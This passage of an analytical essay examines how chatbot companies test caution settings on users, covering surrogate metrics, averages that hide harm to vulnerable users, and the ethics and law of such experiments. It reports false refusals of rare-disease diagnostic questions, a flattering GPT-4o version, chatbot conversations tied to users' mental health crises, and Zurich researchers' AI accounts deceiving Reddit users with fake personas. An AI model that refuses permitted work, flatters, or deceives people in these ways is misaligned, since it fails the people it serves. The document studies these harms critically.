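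A chatbot company could copy the design by giving one group a flattering model and another a candid one for three months, moving everyone to the candid model, and then comparing how people from the two groups handled a quarrel or a calculus problem. It would have to measure something other than visits. Google could see the damage in clicks, which it already tracked, because people who had learned to ignore ads clicked less. But people who become dependent on a chatbot visit it more, so a year of data on return visits would make their dependence look like a lasting success.

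*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that language models should be optimised for well-being, proposes giving volunteers established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, days or weeks after a conversation. It also calls for tests of whether repeated conversations increase users' regret or reliance, or entrench their beliefs. Volunteers may differ from other users. People who have come to believe something false won't report regret, as the ratings of Claude's conversations showed, but follow-ups would still detect harms such as the student's failed exam.

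### Long-term holdouts and the evidence that early results last

A long-term holdout group is a small random share of users whom the company keeps on the old version after everyone else gets the new one. Facebook used one in its two-year comparison of feeds with more and fewer quality signals. Holdouts can measure slow effects without delaying a launch, but the company has to maintain both versions and deny some people an improvement. For a chatbot, the old model also occupies expensive hardware. If the company keeps updating the main product, the comparison soon covers dozens of changes and can't show which one caused a harm.

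Companies have some reason to think they can usually do without long experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that effects seldom change from positive to negative over time. In 95% of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months. Microsoft's researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant result had become significant in the opposite direction.

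This is good evidence that early engagement predicts later engagement, but much weaker evidence about caution settings. The experts said reversals are more common for a few kinds of change, including changes to the quality or relevance of content. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant, people at first searched more to finish the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. When Facebook began sending people only the most relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. A useful warning resembles this kind of improvement, because it interrupts the user now and any benefit comes later.

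Effects on return visits also build slowly. Platforms in the group reported that when they change how content is ranked, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual level. If the effect approaches that level exponentially, a one-week test would show only about 15% of it.

### Short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes

Since few companies will wait a year, they try to predict the long-term result from what they can measure quickly. A common method, the surrogate index, uses past data to learn how people's early behaviour relates to a later outcome, then applies the relationship to each arm of a new experiment. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, explain that it depends on two assumptions:

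- Surrogacy: once the analyst knows a user's early behaviour, knowing which version they had adds nothing to the prediction.
- Comparability: early behaviour relates to the later outcome in the new experiment as it did in the past data.

The surrogacy and comparability assumptions could both easily fail for a chatbot. Suppose people who opened the old model five days a week were doing well six months later, because they came back when it had helped them. A new, more flattering version raises average use from four days a week to five, so the surrogate index predicts that its users will do well too. But if they come back for the flattery, five days of use no longer predicts the same outcome, and surrogacy fails. Comparability fails if the past data come from people who mostly wanted help with code and the new version attracts people who want company.

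Hartog and colleagues use data from 196 experiments at DoorDash, the food delivery company, to show that real experiments violate both assumptions. They instead predict a new experiment's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days, using the results of past experiments that had similar early effects. This method relaxes the assumptions, but it requires many past experiments that ran to the end and recorded the outcome of interest. DoorDash has these for its business metrics, but no chatbot company appears to have published a comparable set for loneliness, lost skills or regret.

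*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a stand-in for A/B tests that Meta has built. A classifier takes a conversation and a candidate reply and estimates how likely the user is to start a new session within six hours of the conversation ending. Meta averages these estimates over 4,832 fixed examples and combines the average with other information about each version of an assistant to predict which version will win a seven-day engagement test. The company has used the results to choose among training checkpoints and system prompts.

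The classifier's scores alone had given the wrong direction in only eight of 286 earlier comparisons, but in the next five experiments they did so in all 22 comparisons between models of different capability. The full method, which also used each model's capability tier, corrected all 22 and made no such error in 113 later comparisons. Without new live results, Meta could not have known that the previously reliable scores were no longer a good substitute for them.

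Li and colleagues carefully tested the inference from six hours to seven days of engagement, and they still treat live experiments as the evidence for a launch. Nobody seems to have tested as carefully whether seven days of engagement predicts how users are doing months later.

### Gains for most users and harm to a few

A company that could measure well-being perfectly might still release a harmful version of a model if it looked only at the average. In this invented example, both changes are on a ten-point scale.

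| Group | Share of users | Change in rating | Change in well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 99% | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Vulnerable users | 1% | +0.5 | −5 |
| Average | 100% | +0.20 | +0.05 |

Satisfaction rises both among the 99% of users who gain a little and among the 1% who lose a lot, so the ratings don't show the harm. Average well-being also rises, because the small gains together outweigh the large losses. With a billion users, ten million people would be much worse off.

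Someone who cares only about total well-being might accept this trade, but many people would not, since a slightly more pleasant chat for 99 people seems a poor reason to ruin the hundredth person's year. The company probably doesn't have to choose, because it can often keep most of the gain without causing the loss. OpenAI attempts this with its safety summaries, which make ChatGPT more cautious only with people whose earlier messages gave cause for concern. An average over all users doesn't reveal that option, because it only measures the effect of giving everyone the same version.

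The company can look for uneven effects by comparing the arms within particular groups. A rule of thumb for survey measures is that detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes 400 people per arm. If vulnerable users are 1% of all users, each arm needs 40,000 people to include 400 of them, which the company can easily enroll. However, a team that checks 20 groups at the 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm, and it has to know which groups to check.

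The people at greatest risk may not know they are at risk. Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* that 61% of “AI psychosis” cases at one large medical centre were first episodes of psychosis. Someone with long-standing bipolar disorder might ask for a more sceptical chatbot, but a person who has not yet had a first episode has no diagnosis to disclose and no reason to ask. Cases at other hospitals may differ, but a company that protected only people who asked for it would miss many patients like these.

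Average use can also hide heavy use by a few people. OpenAI said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that less than 2% of them use it for more than three hours without stopping, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). If 98 teenagers spent ten minutes a day and two spent 200, the average would be 13.8 minutes, which is reassuring about the 98 but gives almost no information about the two heavy users.

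凤凰网 reports that OpenAI also said the teenagers paused or left within five minutes of a break reminder in nearly half of the conversations that had one. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this would be a sign that impulse had been keeping some of them there. But many would have stopped in those five minutes anyway, and OpenAI gave no figure for similar conversations without a reminder, which an A/B test would provide.

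Short experiments also over-represent frequent users, because someone who logs in once a month may not appear during the test week. Sigerson and colleagues call this activity bias. It could make harms to heavy users look more common than they are, and harms to occasional users may not show up. Return visits also don't show why someone stayed away, so a person who was in hospital that week looks the same as one who was on holiday.

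### Victims who are in neither arm

Experiments on users don't measure harm to other people. If a chatbot helps someone secretly read their partner's messages, the company records that the user was satisfied. It collects no data from the partner, who is in neither the test arm nor the control arm. The same is true of someone who receives a convincing fraudulent email or whose employer loses its data to malicious software. A larger or longer experiment wouldn't detect these harms, because it would still collect data only from users.

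Google had a milder version of this problem. Hohnhold and colleagues note that an experiment that randomises users can't measure how a change affects advertisers and publishers, or how they react. Google could at least study advertisers separately because it knows who they are, whereas a chatbot company usually doesn't know who the victim is.

A live experiment also misses benefits to people who aren't test users. When Claude Fable 5 refused to suggest diagnoses for people with rare diseases, the person asking might have been a doctor, and the patient who could have gained from the answer would have been in neither arm of an experiment. Live experiments can therefore understate the harm done by false refusals as well as by harmful answers, so the omission can favour either the more or the less cautious model. When a request mainly affects other people, user metrics can't show which model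 is better.

### Many false refusals against one severe harm

How to weigh the two costs depends heavily on how likely the worst outcome is. Suppose a company is choosing between a strict and a loose filter for questions about dangerous biology. The strict filter causes a million more false refusals a year, each of which wastes $2 worth of somebody's time. The loose filter raises by p the yearly chance that someone uses the model to cause a disaster costing $10 billion. The strict filter is better if

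p × $10 billion > 1 million × $2

which means if p is greater than 1 in 5,000.

| Added yearly chance of disaster (p) | Expected cost of the loose filter | Extra cost of the strict filter | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $2 million | Loose |
| 1 in 5,000 | $2 million | $2 million | Equal |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $2 million | Strict |
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | $2 million | Strict |

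Informed people could disagree about p by more than the range of this table. A live experiment can show how many harmless questions each filter blocks and how many people give up as a result, but it can do almost nothing to narrow the uncertainty about p. A test arm that receives 1% of the traffic for one week covers about one part in 5,200 of a year's use. At 95% confidence, a week without a disaster would rule out only rates above roughly 15,600 disasters a year.

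The cost of refusals is also uncertain. If a few of them delayed a diagnosis or a vaccine, the average cost per refusal might be $200 instead of $2. The strict filter would then cost $200 million and be worth having only if p were above 1 in 50. On this view, Anthropic's crude biology filter for Fable 5 made sense as a short-term measure, since the total cost of false refusals grew while the filter was in place.

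A company could abuse this reasoning by imagining a harm so large that any refusal seems justified. It should have to explain how the model would contribute to the disaster and how much refusing would reduce the risk. If the same instructions are in a textbook or freely available from a rival's model, a strict filter may barely change the probability of the disaster. The evidence for these judgments comes from red teams, experts on the particular threat and records of attempted misuse. This evidence is often poor, but more A/B testing of users would not improve it.

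### Finding unknown harms through live use

Defenders of live testing can reply that nobody can list every harm in advance, and that many are discovered only when people use the product. ChatGPT's history supports this. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one of the first signs that something was wrong came in March 2025, when Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. OpenAI had not tested for this behavior offline.

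The emails revealed a harm that an A/B test of return visits could not, even without a control group. One clear report can be enough to reveal a new kind of harm, but a company needs a comparison to learn how common the harm is or whether a new model makes it worse. Once the company knows what to look for, it can write a test. OpenAI later added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis to its standard safety tests for new models.

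Live use reveals a harm quickly when users can recognise it and have a reason to complain. People posted examples of HH's ridiculous praise within hours, and OpenAI began to withdraw the model within days. The psychological crises took much longer to come to light. People in crisis mostly thought their conversations were going wonderfully, and OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet searching chats for signs of self-harm or distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't prove that the chatbot caused each crisis, but reports like these should have reached the company sooner.

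Someone also has to review the evidence of harm. OpenAI has since begun searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, but the small team that reviews disturbing chats can't keep up with them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Third parties may never report harm, because a person whose partner reads their messages may not find out, let alone learn that a chatbot helped the partner do it.

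Live use therefore works best for discovering harms that are visible and reversible, such as a flattering reply to a joke about a cereal café, in a release small enough to limit the damage while the company watches. Help with a biological weapon meets none of these conditions, since the first confirmed case could be the disaster itself.

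## Whether companies may experiment on users with safety settings

A live experiment may reveal harms that no other method would, but a company still needs to justify running it on people who don't know they are taking part (premise 4). Experiments on social media users have publicly raised the same question, and the argument over them began with Facebook.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

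For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the emotional posts in the feeds of 689,003 people. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) wanted to know whether people who see fewer cheerful or gloomy posts write less cheerfully or gloomily themselves. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one positive word, and negative if it contained at least one negative word.
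2. In one test arm, each positive post had a 10–90% chance of disappearing whenever the person loaded the feed, with the exact chance depending on their user ID. In the other test arm, negative posts disappeared in the same way.
3. Each test arm had its own control arm, which lost a similar number of posts at random.
4. The researchers compared the share of positive and negative words in what people then wrote.

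In Facebook's experiment, people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000 and 0.4 more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words per 1,000 and 0.6 more positive ones. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, which Facebook could detect because about 155,000 people in each arm had posted. The experiment counted words and did not measure how people felt, and a tiny average effect doesn't rule out a larger one on someone who was already depressed.

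According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics of Facebook's emotional contagion experiment mainly complained that participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that no outsider had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. In their paper on the experiment, Kramer and colleagues had written that accepting Facebook's data policy amounted to informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them had worked on the study, decided that the project fell outside its review programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

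In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), defended the decision to publish but worried that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Facebook and the lead researcher apologised. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) note in *Unexpected expectations* that the backlash surprised the researchers, the journal and the company.

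Facebook's defenders pointed out that the company was already altering feeds. People's friends write more than anyone can read, so an algorithm always leaves posts out, and Facebook was constantly testing changes to that algorithm. Nobody had given informed consent to the ordinary feed either. The experiment also addressed an open question, because earlier studies disagreed about whether friends' happy posts or their sad ones made people feel worse.

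That is a good reason to investigate, but a weaker reason to skip consent and review. Researchers could also study emotional contagion without changing any feeds. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014), which Kramer co-authored, found that rain changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts and of their friends' posts in cities where it wasn't raining. But such methods can't show what a particular change to the feed would do, so they couldn't have fully replaced the experiment.

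### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A team linked to the University of Zurich went further than Facebook by lying to people. From November 2024 to March 2025, it ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People there post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three arms. In the first, language models received only the post they were answering. In the second, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's Reddit history. In the third, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the reply. The accounts answered 1,061 posts, and the team excluded those that had since disappeared, leaving 478.

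The replies earned deltas 17%, 18% and 9% of the time respectively, compared with about 3% for human comments. Knowing about the person made almost no difference. The comparison with humans is less reliable than the comparison among the three AI arms, because people choose which posts to answer and the AI accounts didn't.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers' accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers broke the forum's rule against AI comments and told members about the experiment only after it was over. They also lied to the model that profiled the users, telling it that the users had given informed consent, according to instructions quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers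 Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging". It advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the team later described the study as approved. After the forum's moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks minimal and declined to block publication. Reddit then threatened legal action, and the team apologised and decided not to publish.

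The university promised stricter reviews that would involve the online communities concerned. It also denied responsibility, telling Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). Neither the university nor the review, which the researchers could ignore, gave participants much protection.

The Zurich team argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness using a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented. The Zurich experiment may also have harmed people who were not part of it. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, asked whether members would still trust that they were arguing with humans and, if not, whether the forum could serve its purpose.

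### Meyer's defence of corporate experiments

Much of the anger at such studies is about random assignment without consent. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer argues this anger often rests on a mistake she calls the "A/B illusion". People are more suspicious when a company randomly gives them one of two options than when it imposes one of those options on everybody without testing it.

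Meyer's example is an employer who suspects that staff would save more for retirement if a letter told them what colleagues of their age save. The employer could send everyone the usual letter or everyone the new one, and few people would object to either. Sending each letter to half the staff exposes nobody to anything worse, and it shows which letter works. Applied to a chatbot, the argument is:

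1. The company could rightly give version A to all its users without asking them.
2. It could rightly give version B to all its users without asking them.
3. Nobody knows which version is better for the users.
4. In an experiment everyone gets A or B, so nobody gets anything that the company couldn't have given them anyway.
5. The people in the experiment stand to benefit from what the company learns.

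Therefore, the company may assign the versions randomly without asking.

In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015), a post about an article she wrote with Christopher Chabris, Meyer defends corporate experiments only when they are low-risk and asking for consent would spoil the results, not just be inconvenient. She wants people outside the project to review such experiments beforehand and favours telling participants afterwards. If a practice is wrong in itself, such as rigging a feed to swing an election, the company should stop it rather than measure how well it works. If an innovation is likely enough to cause serious harm, it should go through small staged trials, as new drugs do.

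With those limits, Meyer is closer to her critics than the phrase "A/B illusion" suggests. The law professor James Grimmelmann argues in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015) that experiments without consent or institutional oversight raise serious ethical and legal concerns. Meyer also wants oversight, and disagrees mainly about when consent is necessary. Another critic, Ryan Calo, objected that firms sometimes experiment to extract more money from their customers. Premise 5 is false for such experiments, and Meyer excludes them too. A chatbot company that tests which version brings people back more often may be trying partly to serve its users better and partly to make more money from them.

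### Whether people really dislike experiments

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the A/B illusion exists. Across 16 studies, 5,873 people each read about a decision to adopt policy A, adopt policy B or run an experiment comparing the two, and rated how appropriate it was from 1 to 5. In the first study, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors of safety steps that prevent deadly infections. Printing the steps on badges scored 3.93 and putting them on posters scored 4.35, but randomly assigning patients to one or the other scored 2.74. Healthcare workers reacted similarly.

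People also held experiments to a stricter standard of consent than policies. In the four studies whose comments the researchers classified, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy made this complaint, although nobody had asked the people affected by the policy either.

The next table shows the percentage of people who found each decision inappropriate in seven other scenarios. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share who would object to at least one policy if objections to A and B were independent.

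| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% | 22.9% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 28.3% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| Reducing poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% | 32.1% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% | 36.5% |
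| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% | 35.6% |

The last two columns are close in most rows, and *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) bases a criticism on this similarity. It imagines an experiment that gives one group a dessert with dairy and the other a dessert with peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% have good reason to object to the experiment, but they need not dislike experiments as such. The paper estimates that, across the seven scenarios, people would have given whichever policy they liked less an average rating of 3.44, compared with 3.48 for the experiments.

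They also criticized the hospital scenario because only the version with an experiment shows the director having two life-saving measures and withholding one from each patient. They conclude that people object to bad options being tested, or to what the description of an experiment reveals, and not to experimenting itself.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had each of 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people rated the experiment lower than the policy they liked less. About 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. But while 44% ranked the experiment as the worst of the three options, 37% ranked it as the best.

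In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mažar and her colleagues (2023) reported seven further studies with 5,200 people and found too little evidence of a common pattern. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the one direct replication had reproduced the effect, and that the other six studies had changed too many details at once to show why it had disappeared. Some people probably do dislike experiments as such in some situations, but how many depends heavily on the wording.

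None of these scenarios involved a chatbot, and the dispute is about psychology. Even if everyone suffered from the A/B illusion, an experiment could still be wrong because one of the policies it tests is wrong. People can also consistently object to both the experiment and the policies if they think a company should ask permission before imposing any of them.

### Whether the defence covers caution settings

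Meyer's argument works well for two equally accurate explanations of compound interest, or for two wordings of the same refusal. It doesn't fit many differences in caution, because premises 1, 2 and 3 can all fail. It would have been wrong for OpenAI to give everyone HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, because HH broke the company's own rule against flattery. OpenAI's power to release HH therefore didn't justify testing it on some people first.

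Premise 3 is close to what medical researchers call equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which arm of a trial is better for the participants. In medicine, the uncertainty usually has to exist among experts generally, so one doctor's hunch doesn't rule out a trial. For a chatbot, the uncertainty has to concern the users' interests. A company with good evidence about which version handles suicidal users better doesn't have equipoise, even if it doesn't know which version will bring more people back and would learn that from the experiment.

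The Common Rule, the US policy that protects research participants, defines minimal risk as harm no more likely or severe than people ordinarily face in daily life or routine examinations. Review boards can waive consent for minimal-risk research if, among other conditions, the research couldn't practicably be done without the waiver and the waiver wouldn't harm participants' rights or welfare.

Most chatbot experiments are low-risk for most users. But at the rate OpenAI estimated in 2025, each arm of an experiment with 157,000 people per arm would include about 235 who show explicit signs of suicidal planning. A change in caution that is trivial for everyone else may pose more than minimal risk to them.

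A stopping rule can limit the harm if the company sets it in advance. Suppose the current model would give an average of five seriously dangerous replies during an experiment, and the company ends the experiment when the new version gives its tenth. The rule would stop an equally safe version about 3% of the time, a version that was twice as dangerous 54% of the time, and one that was three times as dangerous 93% of the time. Users would already have received ten dangerous replies before the experiment stopped, so the rule can't justify testing a version whose risk is unacceptable. It also works only if someone reads the replies while the experiment runs.

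### More cautious and less cautious arms

Testing a more cautious version of a model on users is usually easier to justify than testing a less cautious one. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version should ask a follow-up question before discussing high doses of a medicine. The company doesn't know whether the question would prevent overdoses or merely annoy nurses, and anyone it annoys can answer it or look elsewhere. A general notice that the company tests new versions is probably enough for consent.

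But caution can be harmful. A refusal can delay treatment, and people with the toxicity filter on their social media feeds reported more anxiety and depression. The company should look for refusals of urgent questions and stop the experiment if it finds many.

Whether a company may test a less cautious model on users depends on what it is relaxing. If staff have reviewed a group of refusals and concluded that the model should have answered, the new version corrects a mistake, and users hardly need to consent to that. But if the company is lowering a safeguard to find out how much harm follows, the users who get the new version bear a risk for the sake of better data or higher engagement.

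OpenAI's experiments with GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol fall between these examples. Both models had done worse than their predecessors on offline self-harm tests. OpenAI therefore had evidence that the new models were worse in an important respect, but it also had reason to doubt that the decline would appear in ordinary conversations. In that situation, the company should fix the fault first or keep the old model's handling of self-harm in both arms. If neither is possible, it should at least recruit adults who know about the concern and agree to take part.

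*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* similarly suggests that researchers run A/B tests on sensitive topics on a platform they control, where they can ask for consent or, if advance notice would distort the results, explain the experiment afterwards.

A user's consent can't justify an experimental arm that endangers other people, such as a partner whose deleted messages the user wants to read, because those people haven't agreed to take part.

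### Withholding a safeguard believed to work

To measure how well a safeguard works, a company may want to withhold it from some users. Whether it may do so depends on how good the existing evidence for the safeguard is. Nobody has shown that break reminders reduce harmful overuse, so withholding them from a random half of adult users seems fair and would test whether they do.

OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, are a harder case. They improved the model's replies in simulations, but better replies may not reduce harm to people, so a strict reader of premise 3 could say that equipoise still exists. Yet the summaries will probably help people in danger and barely burden everyone else, so withholding them to measure their effect is hard to defend.

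For ethical reasons, medical researchers normally compare a new treatment with a proven one, when one exists, rather than with no treatment. A company could likewise give everyone safety summaries and compare two ways of writing them. If it lacks the computing capacity or trained reviewers to introduce a safeguard everywhere at once, a random order is fair and lets it compare users who get the safeguard early with those who get it later. It shouldn't delay the safeguard just to create a control group.

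### Minors and people in crisis

Consent is least reliable for the people who most need protection. Children generally can't consent to research alone, and under the Common Rule researchers normally need a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement. Consent from someone in a manic episode also means little, because the episode itself may make them want a more agreeable chatbot.

Leaving such people out altogether also has a drawback. Meyer points out that women and people with AIDS demanded to be included in medical trials because nobody was studying which treatments worked for them. A company that never tests its replies to suicidal teenagers has to guess what helps them. The fairest experiments would compare two responses that clinicians already consider safe. Clinicians would monitor the results, and parents would be involved unless that put the child at risk.

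Excluding people in crisis from ordinary launch tests isn't enough, because the company can't identify all of them and some become unwell after the test begins. A better precaution is to make both versions of the model behave identically once a conversation shows signs of crisis. The remaining risk comes from crises that neither version detects.

The company also has duties when an experiment goes badly. Returning everyone to the old version stops further harm but doesn't help a user who has already quit their medication on the chatbot's advice. The company could tell users who were given the faulty version when they used it and what was wrong with it, so they could reconsider decisions they made at the time. It could also offer contact with a trained person to users who had the most serious conversations. Notifying users would embarrass the company, which may be one reason to have outsiders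 decide when it is necessary.

### The risk of releasing a model untested

The best objection to strict rules is that they may put more people at risk, because a company that can't experiment may release the new version to everyone at once. Suppose a version seriously harms one user in 100,000. An experiment with 157,000 people in the test arm would harm one or two of them, while an untested release to a billion people would harm 10,000.

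However, the experiment protects the billion only if the company notices those one or two cases, and data on return visits would almost certainly not reveal them. The company would then release the version with more confidence than before and harm the 10,000 as well. A small experiment may therefore offer no protection against harms this rare.

The objection also leaves out a third option that Meyer recognises, which is not to release the version. While users continue with the current working model, the company can run offline tests, replay old conversations or recruit volunteers before deciding whether a live experiment is necessary. The argument from untested releases is stronger when the current model is causing harm, because delay then harms people too.

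### Rules in the United States

US research law leaves most of these decisions to the company. The Common Rule applies to research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company's A/B test usually falls outside the rule on both counts, because the company funds the test itself and uses it only to inform a launch. The Petrie-Flom Center (2014), a health law centre at Harvard, observed that Facebook would have avoided the controversy over its study of users' emotions if it had run the study for purely internal purposes, instead of asking a scientific question and publishing the answer. A chatbot company can avoid similar criticism by not publishing its experiments.

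Some people have tried to close this gap. *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* reports that Bill Clinton and others favoured extending the rule to all research on humans. According to the paper, however, the prevailing view has been that this would be cumbersome and hard to enforce, especially since most of the additional studies would be low-risk.

In 2014 Grimmelmann and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that a Maryland law already extended the Common Rule to research by companies. On their reading, described in Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* (2014), Facebook had broken the law, and so had OkCupid, a dating site that told some badly matched couples they were a good match. University of Maryland's *Was Facebook's Secret Experiment Illegal?* notes that both companies denied wrongdoing. MediaPost reported that the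 two professors also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, that users would consider undisclosed research important when deciding whether to use a service. No court appears to have settled either argument.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they test for harm, particularly to children, before and after release. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders can reveal experiments, but they don't set rules for them.

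California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which might include some general assistants. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

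The law doesn't mention random assignment, but it limits what a company may do to any group in an experiment. A company couldn't lawfully remove the suicide protocol for one group to see whether more people came back, or drop the reminders for a random half of known minors. It can still test different wordings of the referral, or how agreeable the chatbot is the rest of the time. Legislators considered restricting designs that reward users unpredictably to keep them engaged, but dropped that provision before passing the law.

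### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act bans some versions of a model that a company might want to test. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. These bans probably don't cover a somewhat more flattering chatbot, but they might cover one that the company knows encourages delusions in people with a mental illness.

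The Act's rules for testing AI in real-world conditions are much closer to medical research ethics. The company must get its plan approved, obtain participants' informed consent, let them withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. But these rules cover high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, that aren't yet on the market. General chatbots usually don't count as high-risk, so an ordinary A/B test of a chatbot doesn't have to meet these requirements.

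Data protection law applies more widely. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data in an experiment. It will often rely on its "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against users' rights, and users can object. Health information has stronger protection. A company that wants to identify people with signs of psychosis and compare how two models affect them will usually need their explicit consent or another specific exception. This requirement protects people from being profiled, but it also makes it harder to find out whether a model harms them.

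Swiss data protection law could matter in the Zurich case for a similar reason. The canton's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the apparent profiling of Reddit users. Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million in 2025, partly because the company had no effective way to check users' ages. The fine concerned the product's ordinary use of data, not an experiment.

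### What chatbot users agree to

Companies mostly rely on the same kind of consent that Facebook claimed in 2014. In their 2025 privacy policies, OpenAI and Anthropic told users that they might use personal data to improve their services and conduct research. That language is broad enough to cover an A/B test, but it wouldn't lead an ordinary reader to expect the company might randomly assign them a model that warns them less often, or use their return visits to decide how much to warn everyone else.

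Both companies also let people keep their conversations out of model training. That choice covers how the data is used later, which is separate from which model answers today. Someone who switches off training may reasonably believe they have opted out of experiments as well. A separate switch for experiments would correct that belief and, if few people used it, would barely reduce the experiments' statistical power.

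## Decision rules that use live tests without letting them set the limit

Even when users have agreed to take part in an experiment, the company has to decide which questions it will let the results settle. Suppose it is comparing its current model, version A, with two possible replacements. The figures in this example are invented.

| Measure | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
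| False refusals of sensitive but harmless requests | 6% | 3% | 3.5% |
| Return visits compared with A | – | +1% | +0.8% |
| Failures in tested crisis conversations | 2% | 3% | 2.1% |

The last row comes from 9,700 graded conversations per version. Version A failed in 194, B in 291 and C in 204. Before the test, the company decided to accept a rise in the failure rate of less than 0.5 percentage points.

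On user metrics alone, B wins. Other rules often choose differently.

| Rule | Choice | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| One weighted score | A, B or C | How many false refusals count as much as one crisis failure |
| Fixed limit of 2.5%, then user metrics | C | Where the company puts the limit |
| Margin of 0.5 points, then user metrics | C | The margin and the number of graded conversations |
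| Expert veto | Probably C | Whether the experts notice B's fault |
| Questions weeks later | B, or no clear winner | Who answers |
| Settings that users choose | C, with options | Which behaviours stay fixed |

### One weighted score

A company can turn the costs and benefits into a single number. Leaving out return visits for simplicity, the score might be

score = false refusals avoided − k × crisis failures added

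where k is the number of false refusals that count as much as one crisis failure. Suppose a million messages include 20,000 sensitive but harmless requests and 500 messages from people in crisis, and the models fail at the rates in the first table. B avoids 600 false refusals and adds five crisis failures. C avoids 500 and adds 0.5. B has the best score if k is below about 22, C if k is between 22 and 1,000, and A if k is higher still.

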